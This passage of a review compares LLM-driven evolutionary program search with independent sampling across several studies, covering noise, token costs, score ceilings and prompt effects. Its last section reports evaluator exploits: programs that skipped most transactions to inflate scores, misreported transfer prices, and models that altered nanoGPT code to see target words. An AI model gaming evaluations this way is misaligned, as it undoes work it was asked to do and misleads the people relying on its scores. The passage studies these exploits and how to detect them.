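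Timing errors make the small differences hard to interpret. Erol and colleagues timed each plan 50 times and used the fastest time, but repeated estimates for the same TPC-DS plan typically varied by 2.9%. If these errors were independent and Gaussian, the fastest of 20 identical plans would seem about 5% faster than average by luck. That is nearly as large as the median speedup on TPC-DS, so the second premise is in doubt for ordinary queries. The large speedups are more reliable, since most of the top 30 for each database held up when Erol and colleagues timed them again on another machine.

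*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tests language-model search on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each run used 64 programs. One version of the search generated 16 initial programs and then made four edits in each of 12 rounds. Its results were still improving at the end, as were those of two versions that started from existing programs, whereas sampling from the prompt alone gained little after the first few draws.

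### Where independent sampling keeps up

Gideoni and colleagues compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolution system, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method could spend $20 on model use per problem. Independent sampling did better on two problems, tied on two and did worse on five. Three of the losses were by less than 1%. The largest, at 6%, was on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

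These results are less precise than they look. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem because of the expense. Also, although both methods had the same budget in dollars, their draws differed in quality, because ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of stronger and weaker Gemini 2.5 models while independent sampling used only the strongest.

At least one of the ties reflects a limit on the score the methods could reach. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem from analysis in which lower is better, every method reached 0.3521, compared with a previous record of 0.3523. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a much larger improvement than any search had made within the old formulation. When both methods can reach the limit, comparing their scores doesn't show how quickly either one improves.

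A third method shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. On the Heilbronn problem it reached 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve, compared with 0.0356 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.0334 for independent sampling. Earlier programs can therefore be useful even when they aren't selected by score. Some of the apparent benefit of evolution may come from giving the model examples, an effect the linear law doesn't describe.

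The results varied between fields. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve at writing heuristics for eight of ten hard optimisation problems, with only 50 programs allowed per problem. But it matched or beat AIDE, an evolution system designed for machine-learning competitions, in only two of ten such competitions, each with a 24-hour limit.

*Evolution or Illusion*, by Oved and colleagues, draws on 40 runs of 200 edits for each of three evolution systems on five tasks. The best split between more runs and longer runs could differ between systems even on the same task. On PRISM, where the task is to write a program that schedules requests to language models, each system had a total of about 800 edits, and EvoX did best with four runs of 196 edits while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

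Some runs stopped benefiting from further edits after only 40 to 60. The two clearest cases have special explanations:

- On PRISM, EvoX had nothing to gain after 60 edits. A single run scored 26.254 on average, and the best of 40 runs scored 26.256. Another system, AdaEvolve, reached 26.788, so EvoX had got stuck below the maximum.
- On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's score peaked at 40 edits. By then it had probably found the exploit described below, which earned a score that no honest program could approach.

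In the first case, edits to the later winners no longer brought improvements, which contradicts the third premise. The second case is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary gains fade. The study also casts doubt on comparisons based on a single run. On Cloudcast, where the task is to find the cheapest way to send data to several cloud data centres, EvoX ranked last of the three systems with one run and first with 40.

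### The price of an edit

Most studies give each method the same number of programs, but an edit uses more tokens than a fresh program. The prompt for an edit contains the current program and often several earlier ones, and these programs get longer during a run. The prompt for a fresh program contains only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 logged runs of the same three systems. An edit used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and task, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a fresh program.

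They then repeated the comparison with independent sampling, giving both methods the same number of tokens. The table shows evolution's best score divided by independent sampling's best score, with the range over the three systems. The figures for transaction scheduling exclude programs that exploited the evaluator.

| Task | Cost of an edit, in fresh programs | Ratio at equal programs | Ratio at equal tokens |
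|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |

With the same number of tokens, evolution did better by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task and slightly worse on one. It did better by 23% to 28% on the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem.

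The paper concludes that the advantage of evolution is often an artefact of counting programs, but its results suggest that this explains only a small part of the advantage. Outside the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by at most 6% even with equal numbers of programs. Counting tokens instead lowered the average ratio over all 15 combinations only from 1.09 to 1.07.

The extra draws matter little because c_k grows slowly. If each edit costs as much as 5.7 fresh programs, 200 edits should be compared with the best of 1,140 fresh programs instead of the best of 200. In the line model, this lowers the advantage of evolution from 29 times to 24 times. The gains were also small in the experiments, where the last doubling of the number of fresh programs raised the best score by less than 0.5% on three tasks, by 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and by 3.6% on Cloudcast.

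High cost per edit therefore can't explain why the advantage is so far below the line model's prediction. More likely, the gains from successive edits shrink or stop, contrary to the third premise.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Oved and colleagues had only 8,000 fresh programs per task, so they stopped each comparison when those ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, which covers about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, while independent sampling had almost stopped improving, so evolution's lead would probably have grown with a larger budget. But they also chose the best number of evolutionary runs for each budget after seeing the results, which favors evolution because a real searcher can't do that.

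### Ceilings, models and prompts

The ratios also understate evolution's success on tasks where the score has a practical maximum. On circle packing, the best evolutionary run reached 2.636, essentially the best known result, so no search could have achieved a much larger ratio over the same fresh programs. Gideoni and colleagues also got close with independent sampling, reaching 2.632 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, within 0.2% of the record. Beck and colleagues' clear win on this task is therefore compatible with Gideoni and colleagues' near tie, because a small difference in score can separate a record from a good attempt.

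Brilliantov, Bamas and Abbé (2026), in *k-server-bench*, avoid this problem by counting perfect solutions. Their task is to find a formula that satisfies tens of thousands of inequalities related to an open conjecture about algorithms. Each method had ten runs of up to 100 evaluations. The average scores were 0.907 for independent sampling, 0.913 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.938 for another evolution system, LoongFlow, and the scores of individual runs overlapped widely. Only LoongFlow satisfied every inequality, which it did in two runs. On the smaller of two sets of inequalities, independent sampling had no perfect runs, ShinkaEvolve had four and LoongFlow had five. Ten runs per method is a small sample, but the average scores show almost none of this difference.

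Independent sampling also benefits when the candidates are programs because a program, unlike a recipe, can run its own search. Beck and colleagues' record circle packing came from a program that tried 128 starting layouts and improved each one with standard optimisation methods. A single newly sampled program can therefore carry out many rounds of improvement. Brilliantov and colleagues found that language models did better when they wrote a procedure to search for the formula than when they wrote the formula itself. On such tasks, the choice between independent sampling and evolution affects only the search over programs, not the search within each program.

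Evolution has an advantage on the Heilbronn problem in several of these studies. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good program keeps improving it over many steps on this problem, while on their other tasks a fresh program is nearly as good. When they repeated the Heilbronn problem and circle packing with Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again won by more on the Heilbronn problem (17% to 26%) than on circle packing (1% to 7%).

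Evolution's advantage also depends on the model. On Cloudcast, evolution was roughly level with independent sampling when using GPT-5 mini, but it won by 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its average lead with Gemini across the three systems tasks was 30%. A source of edits can be much better at improving some programs than others, so the third premise depends on both the model and the task.

Prompts can be as important as the search method. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes expert hints about what a good arrangement might look like. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, the system matched its earlier record in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. Beck and colleagues removed similar hints and the starting program on circle packing without losing performance, but doing the same on Erdős's problem made the results much worse. If a comparison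 gives only one method a good starting point, that method may therefore do better because of the knowledge it was given rather than because of its search.

Noisy scores can also hide a lack of progress. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design sequences of model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. Each design was evaluated only three times, and the winners seemed much better than they were. All of them did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote over repeated answers. In a retest with ten evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from independent sampling were about equally likely to beat each other. Here the second premise failed because the searches had selected largely for luck. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a quick test for every design and a longer one for the best fifth, which takes about half as much testing as evaluating every design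 thoroughly.

The elaborate parts of evolution systems often add little. Gupta and colleagues compared 30 search designs across 12 combinations of model and problem, using 3.1 million model outputs. Their baseline re-centred on the best program so far, and no design was reliably better across the 12 combinations. Versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler designs. Occasionally editing an older program helped in some cases and hurt in others. The study did not include independent sampling, so it doesn't test the advantage of re-centring itself.

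Gupta and colleagues found a practical way to deal with this uncertainty. Runs that do well early tend to finish well, so a searcher can start several designs, stop the weak ones and give their remaining budget to the others. This approach did better than picking one design at random or running a fixed mixture.

### Programs that skipped the work

Evolution's largest apparent advantage in the studies by Oved and colleagues came from a program that did almost none of its task. The task, transaction scheduling, is to find an order in which a database can complete its transactions as quickly as possible. The evaluator uses three workloads of 100 transactions and computes the score as 1,000,000/(1 + total time). It checks that the transactions in a schedule are valid, but not that every transaction is included.

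AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99, which gave it a total time of 46 and a score of 21,277. This exploit appeared in two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs. The best program that scheduled all 300 transactions had a total time of 227 and scored 4,386. The exploit in OpenEvolve's best program was less obvious, because the program skipped only about 45 transactions in one workload and its score of 4,973 was only 13% higher than that of the best program that skipped none.

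Selection then spread the exploit. In the worst affected run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produces. Independent sampling can find the same exploit, but finding it once doesn't make the next program any more likely to use it. In a re-centred search, later edits start from the program that exploits the evaluator, and legitimate improvements can't outscore it.

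This failure of the second premise differs from measurement noise because the exploit gets the same false score every time and edited copies inherit it. A higher score normally means faster scheduling, but here the search raised the score almost fivefold with an exploit that left 99% of the work undone.

Other evaluators had similar gaps. One Cloudcast program misreported the price of its data transfers and became the best result for its system. In 22 of 120 runs on PRISM, the highest-scoring program was degenerate, such as one that answered only 2% of requests, but a separate check on the success rate kept these programs out of the results. Beck and colleagues strengthened their evaluator for the sets problem after programs exploited it. During early development of the nanoGPT task, models several times changed the code so that the trained network had access to the words it was supposed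 to predict, and Si and colleagues locked down the evaluation in response.

More search makes finding an exploit more likely. Oved and colleagues point out that a study with one to three runs would rarely have found the transaction exploit, whereas 40 runs found it, which changed the ranking of the systems. After they excluded the exploit, AdaEvolve's lead over independent sampling on that task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

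Oved and colleagues checked a program for exploits only when it would otherwise have set a new record for its run. For each check, they reran the program and counted the transactions it scheduled. This took about six checks per run instead of 200. They also suggest recording, during the search, how much of the task each program completes, which would make the reruns unnecessary.
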